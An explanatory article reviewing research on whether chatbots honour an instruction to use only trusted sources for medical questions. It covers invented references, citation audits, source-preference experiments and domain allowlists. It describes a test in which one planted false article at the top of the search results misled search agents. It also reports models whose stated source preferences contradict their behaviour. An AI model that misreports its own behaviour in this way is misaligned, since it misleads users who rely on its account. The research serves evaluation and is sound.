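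The share of invented references also varied by topic. The three models invented 7% of references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, where there have been several large trials, and half of those on combined brain monitoring, which has no large randomised trials. These figures are rough, with only 30 references per topic, but they fit the evidence that models memorise prominent papers best. If the pattern holds, invented references will be most common on obscure questions, where patients are least able to notice them.

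In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) asked ChatGPT for three PubMed-indexed references on each of 15 topics. Only 11 of the 45 references were fully accurate, and 15 could not be verified as PubMed articles. Eight of the 11 accurate references were the same review article, repeated under different topics. The search function was on, but the output did not show whether ChatGPT had used it. The study tested only one conversation.

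A much larger test, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, had better results. Five graders collected 2,736 references on orthopaedic recommendations, and only 7% were invented. About half still contained some error, most often in the PubMed number. ChatGPT can search automatically, so retrieval may partly explain the low rate of invented references.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without search. When the models answered research questions without search, the reference itself failed the paper's check for 28% of claims by GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and 39% of claims by Claude Opus 4.5. The check was strict, so these figures include real papers cited with wrong details. Search cut both figures to about 7%, but models with web access still invent some references (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs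 and Deep Research Agents*, 2026).

Asking for an identifier doesn't ensure that the reference supports the claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions in seven citation formats. When the models were told to cite PubMed numbers, every number led to a real article. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any number of the right length will do that. But a model trained to check citations judged that the article failed to support the claim in 96% of cases for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. In one example, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers.

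A model can also avoid inventing a paper by citing sources vaguely. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested answers about surgery for a birth condition of the penis. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations, 34 mentioned guidelines without enough detail to identify a document, and only three were fully verifiable. The reviewers verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. "According to FDA guidance" would be a similarly vague citation for the woman asking about ibuprofen at 24 weeks. It would seem to meet her request without telling her whether the guidance dates from before or after the 2020 change.

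She could ask the chatbot to say whether it has searched, and to give no references if it hasn't. If it gives some anyway, the title is the best thing to look up, because *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that when models cite real papers, they make the fewest errors in titles and the most in DOIs.

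## How models choose between sources

When a chatbot does search, its answer depends on which pages the search tool returns and how much the model relies on each. The answer to the ibuprofen question could go wrong at either step. The search might return only the FDA's old label page, or it might return the 2020 warning as well and the model might still follow the label.

Counting the links under an answer doesn't separate the model's choice of sources from what the search returned. To isolate that choice, researchers have to supply the documents themselves and change only the source names on them.

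### What Google's AI Overviews cite

The largest counts of citations come from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. Few searches include instructions about sources, so these counts fairly represent what Google's system cites for health questions by default.

*Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) reports on 50,807 German-language health queries that the company SE Ranking ran from Berlin in December 2025. YouTube received 20,621 of the 465,823 citations in AI Overviews (4.43%), more than any other domain. The next most cited were the public broadcaster NDR (3.04%) and the medical reference work MSD Manuals (2.08%). In Google's ordinary results for the same queries, YouTube ranked eleventh.

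More than 95% of the citations still went to other sites. The comparison with ordinary search results also leaves out the video boxes Google often shows among them, so it understates how much YouTube a searcher would normally see.

SE Ranking put 34.45% of the citations in a "more reliable" group, which includes hospitals, health insurers, pharmacies and certified health portals. Government bodies and academic journals together made up about 1%. That looks too low because, going by Deda's other numbers, gesundheitsinformation.de alone received about 1.25% of all citations, and Deda calls it the government's official health portal. SE Ranking must have counted it in another category.

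Google told The Guardian in defense of its system, according to the technology news site TechSpot, that AI Overviews draw on credible information "regardless of format", that many hospitals and medical professionals publish on YouTube, and that the results of one German-language study don't apply worldwide. It also pointed out that 24 of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels. SE Ranking had reported that figure but warned that those 25 videos account for less than 1% of the YouTube links, and it didn't check who made the rest. The study therefore shows that the overviews often cite YouTube, but not that they often cite bad videos.

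Another difference is that SE Ranking judges a video by the site that hosts it, while Google judges it by the organisation that made it.

SE Ranking sells tools for tracking which sites AI Overviews cite, so it benefits from the finding that these citations differ from search rankings. Its data is a single snapshot from one country. Hannah van Kolfschooten, a researcher at the University of Basel, concluded from the data that visibility and popularity drive the system more than medical reliability does. The citation counts fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't include the pages that Google's system read but did not cite.

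A newer audit in English also found a shift away from official sites. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, in September 2026. They compared each overview's citations with the top five ordinary results. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and academic and government sites such as the Cleveland Clinic and the NHS less often.

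The team also scored the pages on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether a page gives its authors' credentials, its references and its dates. The pages cited in the overviews scored lower on four. Part of the gap may arise because overviews with any citations cited an average of 8.5 pages, and a list of eight or nine pages will usually include weaker ones than a list of the top five.

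About 9% of the overviews cited no sources. The share was 17.6% for questions the team classed as high risk, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% for low-risk ones.

### What ChatGPT cites

ChatGPT seems to draw more on institutions. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions on 11 January 2026, requesting sources with links each time. Of the 615 citations, 30.6% went to medical institutions, 19.3% to government sites and 12.4% to commercial health sites. The paper's main figure is 75.7% for established institutional sources, but that group includes Wikipedia, the most-cited source at 10.7%. Without Wikipedia, the share is 65%.

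The request was for links, without specifying that they be trusted, so these figures are a rough baseline for judging whether the Consumer Reports sentence improves the results. They come from one small sample on one day.

About 41% of the cited pages dated from before 2020 or showed no date. Only 13.4% of the government pages carried a statement that a medical expert had reviewed them, compared with 71.1% of the commercial ones. Anyone who judged pages by such visible signs would favour the commercial sites.

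The number of citations also varies widely. *Sources of Truth* (2026) covers 1,140 answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews, in English and six other languages. A typical English answer from any of the three had 10 to 12 citations, but a few very long lists raised ChatGPT's average to 32. The ten longest lists all came from ChatGPT, in answers about medication or treatment guidelines. Yet 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations.

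### How much depends on the search tool

None of these audits separates the search tool's contribution from the model's. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *SourceBench*. They put 100 general questions to 12 systems: eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google Search. They graded 3,996 pages from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern content (relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality). The other five are recency, openness about the page's owner, openness about its author, the site's reputation and clarity of layout. Each content measure counts one and a half times as much as each of the others towards a total out of 100.

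GPT-5 came first with a score of 89.1, and Google Search, represented by its top five results, came seventh with 79.9. Google's results were slightly more relevant than the pages GPT-5 cited (3.95 against 3.92), but GPT-5's pages scored well above Google's on factual accuracy (4.77 against 4.22) and site reputation (4.74 against 4.23). Only 16% of the pages GPT-5 cited appeared in the first five pages of Google's results. A model can therefore depart from Google's ranking and cite better pages, though the AI Overviews in the health audit also departed from it and cited somewhat worse ones.

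A page's recency had almost no correlation with any other measure. Pages from reputable sites were no more likely to be up to date than other pages. The FDA's old ibuprofen label, for example, comes from a reputable site but is outdated.

In a further experiment, the team tested two versions of the DeepSeek model, a plain one and one that reasons step by step, with two search tools: Tavily, which had come last in the main ranking, and Gensee, which had come third. Applying the main ranking's formula to the published grades gives the plain version with Tavily a score of about 79. Switching to Gensee raised this to about 85, and switching to the reasoning version while keeping Tavily raised it to about 86. Improving either the search tool or the model helped by a similar amount, but doing both gave only 83.

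The questions were not medical, and the grading was done by a language model that had been calibrated on only 45 human-graded pages. One of the researchers, Yiying Zhang, also works for the company that makes Gensee.

### How a source's name changes the answer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied only the model's choice, without a search. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in only one detail, such as whether a woman named Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 or 14 August 1987. The models could not know the answer from training, and both values were equally plausible. They built 7,440 such pairs of tables.

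Each model had to choose between answers A and B. Instead of counting choices, the team measured the probability that the model gave to A as a share of the total for A and B. They did this once without sources and once with a source named above each table. The source preference score is the difference:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date (A) a probability of 0.40 when neither table has a source. The team then labels the 1986 table "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the 1987 table with a social media username, and the probability of A rises to 0.65. The score is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points in favour of the registry.

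Without the subtraction, the model's preference for the registry would look smaller than it is, because the model leaned towards the other date to begin with. Many models favour an answer because of its position in the list, so the team also ran every pair in both orders.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The team then added the option "Can't be answered", which was the correct response because nothing in the tables showed which value was right. Most models still usually picked one of the two values, and the ranking stayed the same.

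Newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers also had an advantage. The advantage disappeared when the team relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the large number alone did not cause it.

Even without being told to, these models lean towards the kinds of source that Consumer Reports recommends. But the civil registry and the newspapers were invented, so none had a record of accuracy. The models responded to the kind of organisation that a name suggested, and an invented agency with an official-sounding name would probably benefit in the same way. A real agency would keep its advantage even after its pages got worse, and the CDC's page on autism did get worse. Schuster and colleagues caution that lobbyists can capture institutions and that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

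The experiment is also very different from ordinary chatbot use. The models were older and mostly small, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Competing medical claims are also rarely equally plausible, and a model usually has some knowledge to compare them with.

### Repetition can outweigh authority

The preference for official sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media and varied how often the social media claim appeared. The results table shows the average change in the preference score for each arrangement, compared with a single social media table from one user.

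| Social media claim | Average change in score (percentage points) | Which source the models favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

Repeating a text influenced the models more than adding witnesses did, although it would be reasonable to give two independent witnesses more weight than one. Naming two witnesses above a single table made little difference, while pasting in one user's table twice had nearly as much effect as including tables from two users.

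Web searches often return repeated text, because news sites reprint press releases and health sites copy each other's wording. Suppose a search on ibuprofen returned the FDA's 2020 warning once and the older "last 3 months" wording on four other pages. Even a model that generally prefers government sources could favour the outdated advice because it is repeated. This extrapolates from invented tables, and current chatbots may handle repetition better.

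Developers can reduce the problem with further training. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by almost four-fifths. Prompting alone usually weakened the effect without restoring the original ranking.

### Asking a model which sources it trusts

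A user might try to learn about these preferences by asking the chatbot. Schuster and colleagues tested this by asking 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no tables to compare. They used 15 pairs of sources, such as government and newspaper or older and younger people, and compared each model's answers with how it had behaved, making 195 comparisons in all.

In 139 of them, the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, the stated preference was the opposite of the behaviour. For instance, two models favoured claims from younger people over those from older people when the tables conflicted, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

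The reversals mostly occurred where a model had behaved differently from the others. A chatbot that rates government sources above social media therefore probably does favour them, but probably less strongly than its answer suggests. The answer also doesn't show that repetition can reverse the preference.

### Source preference in real searches

Newer models working with real search results also favour certain sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each model searched the web, saw up to ten results and selected those worth showing to the user. The researchers treated the website's domain as the source.

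A model might choose a site more often because its products are better or because it appears higher in the list. To rule this out, the team compared only items that met the same requirements, as judged by a separate model that couldn't see where they came from. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models still preferred some sites to others. All favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer.

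The team then compared pairs of items in which one met one more requirement than the other, such as a hotel that had everything the user asked for and a hotel that lacked one feature. They counted the cases in which the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. For sites the model neither clearly preferred nor avoided, the figure was 19%.

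Preferred sites might still have had better descriptions or some other advantage that the requirements didn't cover. So Song and colleagues swapped only the source labels, keeping each item's title and text the same. In the search for research papers, the closest of the three to medical questions, items were 9 to 21 percentage points more likely to be chosen with a preferred label. In shopping, the difference ranged from 19 to 65 points.

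The models had only titles, short extracts and web addresses, and could not open pages. A chatbot that reads whole pages has more information and may rely less on the address.

Training can produce such a preference even if nobody intends it, because a model can learn to treat a source's name as a sign of quality. Song and colleagues invented pairs of online shops and trained three small models on examples of good and bad product choices. When the better product carried a particular shop's name 80% of the time, the models went on to choose that shop in 70% to 75% of new cases where both products were equally good. When the better product carried the name only 20% of the time, they chose the shop in 25% to 29% of such cases.

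The shortcut matters most when information is missing. Some models justified choosing a preferred retailer's product, whose price they could not see, by reasoning that the retailer was usually cheap. Showing the same price for both products weakened the preference in all five models that Song and colleagues tested. Models might similarly rely on a publisher's reputation when a medical search result omits its date or the stage of pregnancy it applies to. The team did not test health questions, though, and findings about choices such as hotels may not apply to medical claims.

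### False advice in hospital notes

In a study published in the January 2026 issue of *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested whether models could identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that they ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, using three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted by two physicians; 140 examples of misinformation from online forums; and a set of short invented cases. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives smaller totals of nine models and over a million prompts.

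Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted a false claim in 46.1% of tests with hospital notes and 8.9% of tests with social media posts. The rate across all the material was about 32%. One note contained false advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the wording of a claim affects the models' response more than its accuracy does. The gap between hospital notes and forum posts doesn't establish that, because the two sets contained different claims. The posts repeated well-known health myths, such as the benefits of rectal garlic, which the models may have seen debunked many times in training. Physicians made up the false claims in the notes, and each was a single recommendation in a realistic medical document. A better test would put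 the same false claim in both a note and a post.

Another part of the study changed only the wording around each claim. Adding that a senior clinician endorsed the claim made the models accept it more often overall, though it made no material difference for the social media posts. Adding that many people supported the claim reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted more than 60%. All the models tested are now old, and larger models generally did better, so current chatbots may well make fewer such errors. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, who co-led the study, calling for built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact.

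The findings are most relevant to patients who paste their own records into a chatbot. A hospital discharge note meets almost any definition of a trusted source, so telling the model to use only trusted sources gives it no reason to question a mistake in the note.

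## Telling a model to ignore sources it should not trust

Models tend to favour official-looking sources without being asked, but repeating a claim can outweigh that preference. Someone who types "rely only on trusted sources" hopes to strengthen the preference. Researchers have tested a similar instruction by giving models good and bad documents together and telling them to discard the bad ones.

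### Instructions and constraints

A constraint, such as an allowlist, is a rule that software enforces. The model can't use a page it never receives, however persuasive the page is.

Models follow instructions only because developers train them to. Developers show the model many examples of requests with good responses, then reward it for answers that human or automated graders prefer. Graders usually prefer answers that do what the user asked, so the model learns a tendency to follow instructions. How reliably it follows one depends on the wording, the rest of the context and the difficulty of the task.

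An instruction to rely only on trusted sources is harder to follow than "Answer in three sentences". The model has to judge every page and keep the content of the rejected pages out of its answer, even though those pages are still in its context. Compliance is also harder to check. Anyone can count sentences, but a grader who reads the finished answer can see only that the links lead to respectable sites, not whether a sentence came from a blog. Training may therefore be better at teaching models to cite trusted sources than to rely on them.

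A model that strongly tends to follow the better page can still make errors in a long answer. Suppose it follows the worse page in 3% of cases where a good page and a bad one conflict. If it has to settle ten such conflicts in one answer, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. An allowlist that kept out the bad pages would prevent all of these errors.

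### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Each company publishes a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives priority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from the developer who built the product, then to the user's. Text on a web page has no authority by default, so a model should treat any command it finds there as information. On disputed topics, OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant views, particularly those backed by reliable sources.

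Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order of authority and also treats commands in retrieved documents as information. Its guidance on source quality is more explicit, and says Claude should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites.

A request to use only trusted sources is consistent with both documents, and a model that behaved as intended would do part of this without being asked. But the documents describe the companies' aims and shape behaviour mainly through training, so they can't guarantee that a particular answer ignores an unreliable page.

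### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), measured how well models discard bad sources when told to. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources. Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia were the reliable ones. The other four were the forums Reddit and 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling texts with no named source. Because the subjects were invented, a model could learn about them only from these documents.

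Each document came with a web address, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant pages to imitate search results. The prompt told the model to evaluate the quality of the sources and "discard those that are less trustworthy". There were three tasks:

1. The model answered a factual question, such as how many people an agency employs, when only an untrustworthy document contained an answer. The correct response was "I don't know".
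2. The model answered a similar question when a reliable and an unreliable document gave different numbers.
3. The model wrote a short factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each of which contained a fact that the other did not. The summary failed if it used the unreliable document's fact.

The table shows how often four models failed when the bad source was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the good source was Britannica. All the models except GPT-4o are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

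| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only fan fiction has an answer | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Summary from both | 29.5% | 33.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

### One bad source and nothing better

The models did worst on the first task, which looks the easiest. Every model failed more than 35% of the time with every type of bad source, and most almost always repeated the bad source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with failure rates from 37% for 4chan to 71% for fan fiction. Yet all the models could identify the better sources when the researchers asked about this separately.

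The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe it as telling models to ignore any source that isn't unambiguously trustworthy, but its actual wording covers only "less trustworthy" sources. That comparison is odd when a single document has the answer, and a model might reasonably interpret it to mean that the best available source is good enough. "Rely only on" is stricter and might produce more abstentions.

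A patient would face the same problem with a question that official sites don't address, such as whether a rare supplement interacts with a new drug. The only page with a clear answer might belong to a company that sells the supplement. The models' behaviour on the first task suggests that many would repeat the company's claim.

### A good source and a bad one that disagree

Models were much better at choosing between two sources. o3 failed in less than 10% of cases for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources, while GPT-4o failed in 10% to 34% of cases across the pairs. So the models used differences in quality when they had an alternative. Reasoning mattered more than size. The small reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4o, and larger models were often no better than smaller ones in the same family.

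The researchers repeated this task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted an invented detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, that differed between the two. GPT-4o failed 29% of the time, up from an average of 20% on the synthetic documents, and Gemini failed 24% of the time, up from 9%. The real articles were more alike in style than the synthetic documents, which may have made the unreliable ones harder to spot.

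Most of Gemini's failures on the news articles were "I don't know" answers, which the test counted as wrong. When the researchers asked for an explanation, Gemini's responses usually described the Reuters article as more trustworthy, even though its original answers had not followed that article. For someone with a medical question, an unnecessary "I don't know" is much less dangerous than a false answer, so the failure rate makes Gemini look worse than it was.

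### Keeping bad material out of a summary

The third task is closest to what a chatbot does with a medical question, because the answer combines material from several pages. Reasoning helped least on this task, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources. All the models used facts from Reddit in most of their summaries, though Reddit is less clearly untrustworthy than fan fiction, since some of what people post there is true.

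In one of Gemini's failures, it wrote early in its reasoning that the fan fiction was creative writing and that it should use it only if another source confirmed it. No other source did, but Gemini's draft still included the story's suggestion that the invented agency might give grants to local projects, and its final summary named the grant programme. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that the model often stopped following its own warning as its reasoning went on.

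When two pages contradict each other, the model at least has a reason to compare them, but it has no such reason when one page makes a claim that no other page addresses. If a wellness blog says that a certain herbal tea is a safe substitute for ibuprofen in pregnancy, and the official pages don't mention the tea, the claim could end up in an answer whose information about ibuprofen is all correct.

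The test didn't cover outdated official pages. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that discarding outdated information is probably harder than discarding fan fiction. For ibuprofen at 24 weeks of pregnancy, the old label and the 2020 warning both come from the FDA, so an instruction to discard the less trustworthy source gives the model no reason to prefer either.

These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, which current models have surpassed. Later experiments have used somewhat newer models and let them run their own searches.

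### A false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and made about 43% of the sites unreliable. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions about these worlds, ten times each. They could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. The prompt included the warning "Be skeptical: not every source is reliable" and an instruction to cross-check several sources where possible.

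In half of the runs, the search tool put one false article at the top of the results for the model's first search. Every true article was still available.

| Model | Accuracy with normal results | Accuracy with one false article on top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition. GPT-5 searched only slightly more when the false article was there, averaging 6.6 tool calls instead of 6.5. The models also stayed confident in their answers.

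One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles put it at $2.5 million, and the false article put it at $8.7 million. GPT-4o opened only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million.

This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition can outweigh authority, since here the model chose a claim made in one article over a claim made in four. But a model that opens only the first result doesn't see the repetition. The false article also called the true figure a common mistake, which gave the model a reason to discount the other articles. An article that called the FDA's 20-week threshold a misreading of the agency's advice might have the same effect.

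People using the same search tool correctly answered 98% of 50 sampled questions with normal results and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur present this only as evidence that the questions were answerable. The participants knew the world was invented, and they seem to have seen each question twice, once in each condition, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

The experiment had no runs without the warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped. GPT-5 might have scored lower than 18.2% without it. The results do show that a general warning was not enough to protect these models. The test was severe, because the false article was written for the particular question and always came first. Few patients will face that when they ask an ordinary question about ibuprofen, but some publishers try to push misleading health pages up the rankings.

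### Sources that look bad but are right

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, varied how trustworthy a source looked separately from whether it was correct. They replaced the search tool with a program that wrote one document for each search. The program could make an accurate document look like a page from a known junk website, with a sensational style and a matching address, or put serious errors in a respectable-looking page. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections.

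The researchers gave the GPT models no instruction about trust, so the experiment measured their default caution. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini abstained on 14.0% of questions when every page looked respectable and on 22.5% when every page looked like junk. With high effort, it reached the limit of 100 searches on 32.0% of questions when the pages looked respectable and on 62.7% when they looked like junk. Some small systems hardly reacted. Search-R1, a model trained specifically to search, answered about 80% of questions correctly however bad the pages looked.

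Search-R1's accuracy did not fall, because the junk pages were factually correct. A model that strictly followed "rely only on trusted sources" would have declined to answer questions it could have answered correctly. That is often reasonable in medicine, where a page's appearance may be the only warning a reader gets, but someone who wants an answer may not welcome it.

The respectable-looking pages with false content caused the reverse problem. On the easier collection, GPT-5-mini with medium effort still answered 60% of questions correctly when every page it found was wrong. It had answered about 66% correctly without search, so it was probably drawing on what it had learned in training rather than on the pages. On the harder collection, where the models had almost no relevant knowledge from training, accuracy with false pages dropped almost to zero.

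A model that strictly followed "rely only on trusted sources" could not use its memory to reject false claims on an official page, such as the CDC's page on vaccines and autism.

### Why some corrective prompts work

Two experiments on whether a prompt can change a model's source preferences had more consistent results than it might seem. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that telling models to disregard their preferences was largely ineffective, while Song and colleagues reduced those preferences with a targeted prompt.

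Khan and colleagues gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from outlets on the political left, centre and right. Each model had to choose the article that best met journalistic standards. When the researchers showed the outlets' names, most of the larger models shifted towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When they swapped the names between articles, the choices shifted noticeably with the names. The researchers then added the instruction "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and told the models to judge only the quality of the article. This did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

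Song and colleagues tried their prompts on the shopping task with missing prices, in which five models chose between a retailer they favoured and one they tended to avoid. Without a corrective prompt, the models chose the favoured retailer's product 69% to 96% of the time. Telling the models that the source had nothing to do with the price changed that rate by at most about one percentage point. Telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap cut it by 7 to 23 points.

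In both experiments, telling a model not to use a source's reputation had little effect. Song and colleagues had success with giving the model a different belief about a particular retailer, though that belief may not be true. As they point out, this counters the preference without removing its cause, and the person writing the prompt has to know which source the model is avoiding.

Khan and colleagues also found that models respond well when told what to base a choice on. In a second test, models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to choose by price raised how often it picked the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%, and telling it to choose by delivery speed raised how often it picked the fastest from 54% to 69%.

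| What the prompt told the model | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore your preconceptions about the sources | Choose a news article | Little change, sometimes a stronger preference |
| The source has nothing to do with the price | Choose a product | −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points for the favoured retailer |
| The other retailer is usually cheap | Choose a product | −7.4 to −22.5 points for the favoured retailer |
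| Choose by price | Choose a seller | +21.6 points for the cheapest seller |

Unlike the prompts that failed, which asked models to suppress a preference, the Consumer Reports sentence asks them to apply one they already have, for institutions over individuals. Models should therefore be more likely to follow it. But a model can't read trustworthiness off a page the way it can read a price off a listing, so it still has to rely on its own idea of which sources are good.

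Naming the sources should make the request more like "choose by price", because the model can compare a page's address with the names in the prompt. None of these experiments tested that, and matching an address wouldn't catch a bad page on a named site. The shopping results suggest that a specific correction, such as "the FDA changed its advice on this in 2020", would help more than another request to be careful, but a patient who knows enough to write one has little need to ask.

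### The case for typing it anyway

The instruction takes a few seconds to type and works in any chatbot. The review *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* describes better prompting as an inexpensive method that requires no change to the model, and found that it reduced false statements significantly, though not in every case.

The instruction may also improve the search itself. When the pages in DeepStress looked like junk, the GPT models more often named a particular source or website in their next query, and slightly more often added words such as "official" or "reliable source", without any instruction about trust. A user who asks for trusted sources at the start might prompt the same kind of query before the model has read anything bad. If the search then returned fewer bad pages, the model would have fewer to ignore. Rousseau and colleagues call this part of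 their analysis exploratory, and they didn't test whether a user's request has the same effect.

The best evidence that the instruction helps comes from the second task in the SMeL Test, in which reasoning models nearly always followed the good source when it contradicted a bad one. This is relevant because a search on a common medical question will usually find at least one good page. Current chatbots reason more, and probably better, than the models in that test. If they have also improved at keeping bad material out of summaries, the instruction could work considerably better now than the scores suggest. But Ahdritz and Kleiman gave every model the warning, so the test doesn't show whether the warning caused the good results or the models would have preferred Britannica to fan fiction anyway.

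None of these experiments compared medical answers with and without the instruction. Weller and colleagues did so for their PubMed prompt, but without search, and accuracy on medical questions rose by less than two percentage points. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, sorts methods for reducing false statements in medical AI into seven categories, none of which is a typed rule about sources. It reports that retrieval reduced false statements by 30% to 50%, and that systems in which an expert oversees the output reduced them by 85% to 95%.

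A direct test would give a current chatbot the same medical questions and search results in every run, and in half of the runs also tell it to use only trusted sources. Doctors could then check whether the instruction changed the claims in the answers, and not only the links below them. They would also need to count the questions the chatbot declined to answer, since a model can avoid bad sources by answering fewer questions.

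## Restricting the search itself to approved sites

An allowlist keeps bad pages out of the model's context. If the model is only told to ignore those pages, they stay in its context and can still influence the answer.

### What an allowlist guarantees

An allowlist guarantees that the search returns only pages from listed domains. If the list contains only the FDA's website, a search on ibuprofen in pregnancy can't return a parenting forum, however the user words the question. The model still writes its own queries, and the allowlist doesn't control how it uses the results.

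The guarantee covers only the search, so the model can still add material it learned in training to its answer. The list also doesn't apply to text that enters the context another way, such as a blog post the user pastes into the chat.

The citations that the search tool attaches to an answer come from its results, so they link to sites on the allowlist. But the model can also add a reference from memory, which the allowlist doesn't check.

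### What the makers' filters offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer domain filters to developers. OpenAI accepts up to 100 domains and automatically includes their subdomains. Anthropic also lets developers specify part of a website, so they could allow an agency's drug safety pages but not its press releases. Perplexity's filter takes up to 20 entries, according to *Perplexity Search*, a guide from TanStack, which makes programming tools. An entry can be a whole top-level domain, such as .gov. Software could then enforce a "government websites" rule, at least for the United States, but the filter would still admit the CDC's page on vaccines and autism.

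| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the list | Up to 100 domains | A very long list can cause an error | Up to 20 entries |
| Can an entry name part of a site? | By subdomain | Yes | Yes |
| Can one request both permit and block sites? | Yes, in OpenAI's own sample | No | No |

OpenAI's sample list for questions about semaglutide includes www.fda.gov, but that entry would probably not cover accessdata.fda.gov, where the FDA keeps its database of approved drug labels. The list also includes PubMed, which mostly holds abstracts. The full papers are on other sites, so a model restricted to this list would often have only the abstract to work from.

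A filter can also block named sites and allow all others. This is much weaker, because the developer has to think of every bad site in advance. A list that blocked Reddit and Quora would not have stopped the bixonimania preprints. Blocking may also fail at times. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that blocked sites got through in 13 of 213 cases. This is one user's report about blocking, so it is weak evidence about allowlists, but it is a good reason to check the results.

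OpenAI's tool can return the address of every page the model consulted, including those it didn't cite, so a developer can check them against the list of approved sites.

A filter has no effect if the model answers without searching, so the developer also has to require a search. OpenAI's older programming interface, Chat Completions, has models that always search before they answer, but it doesn't support domain filters.

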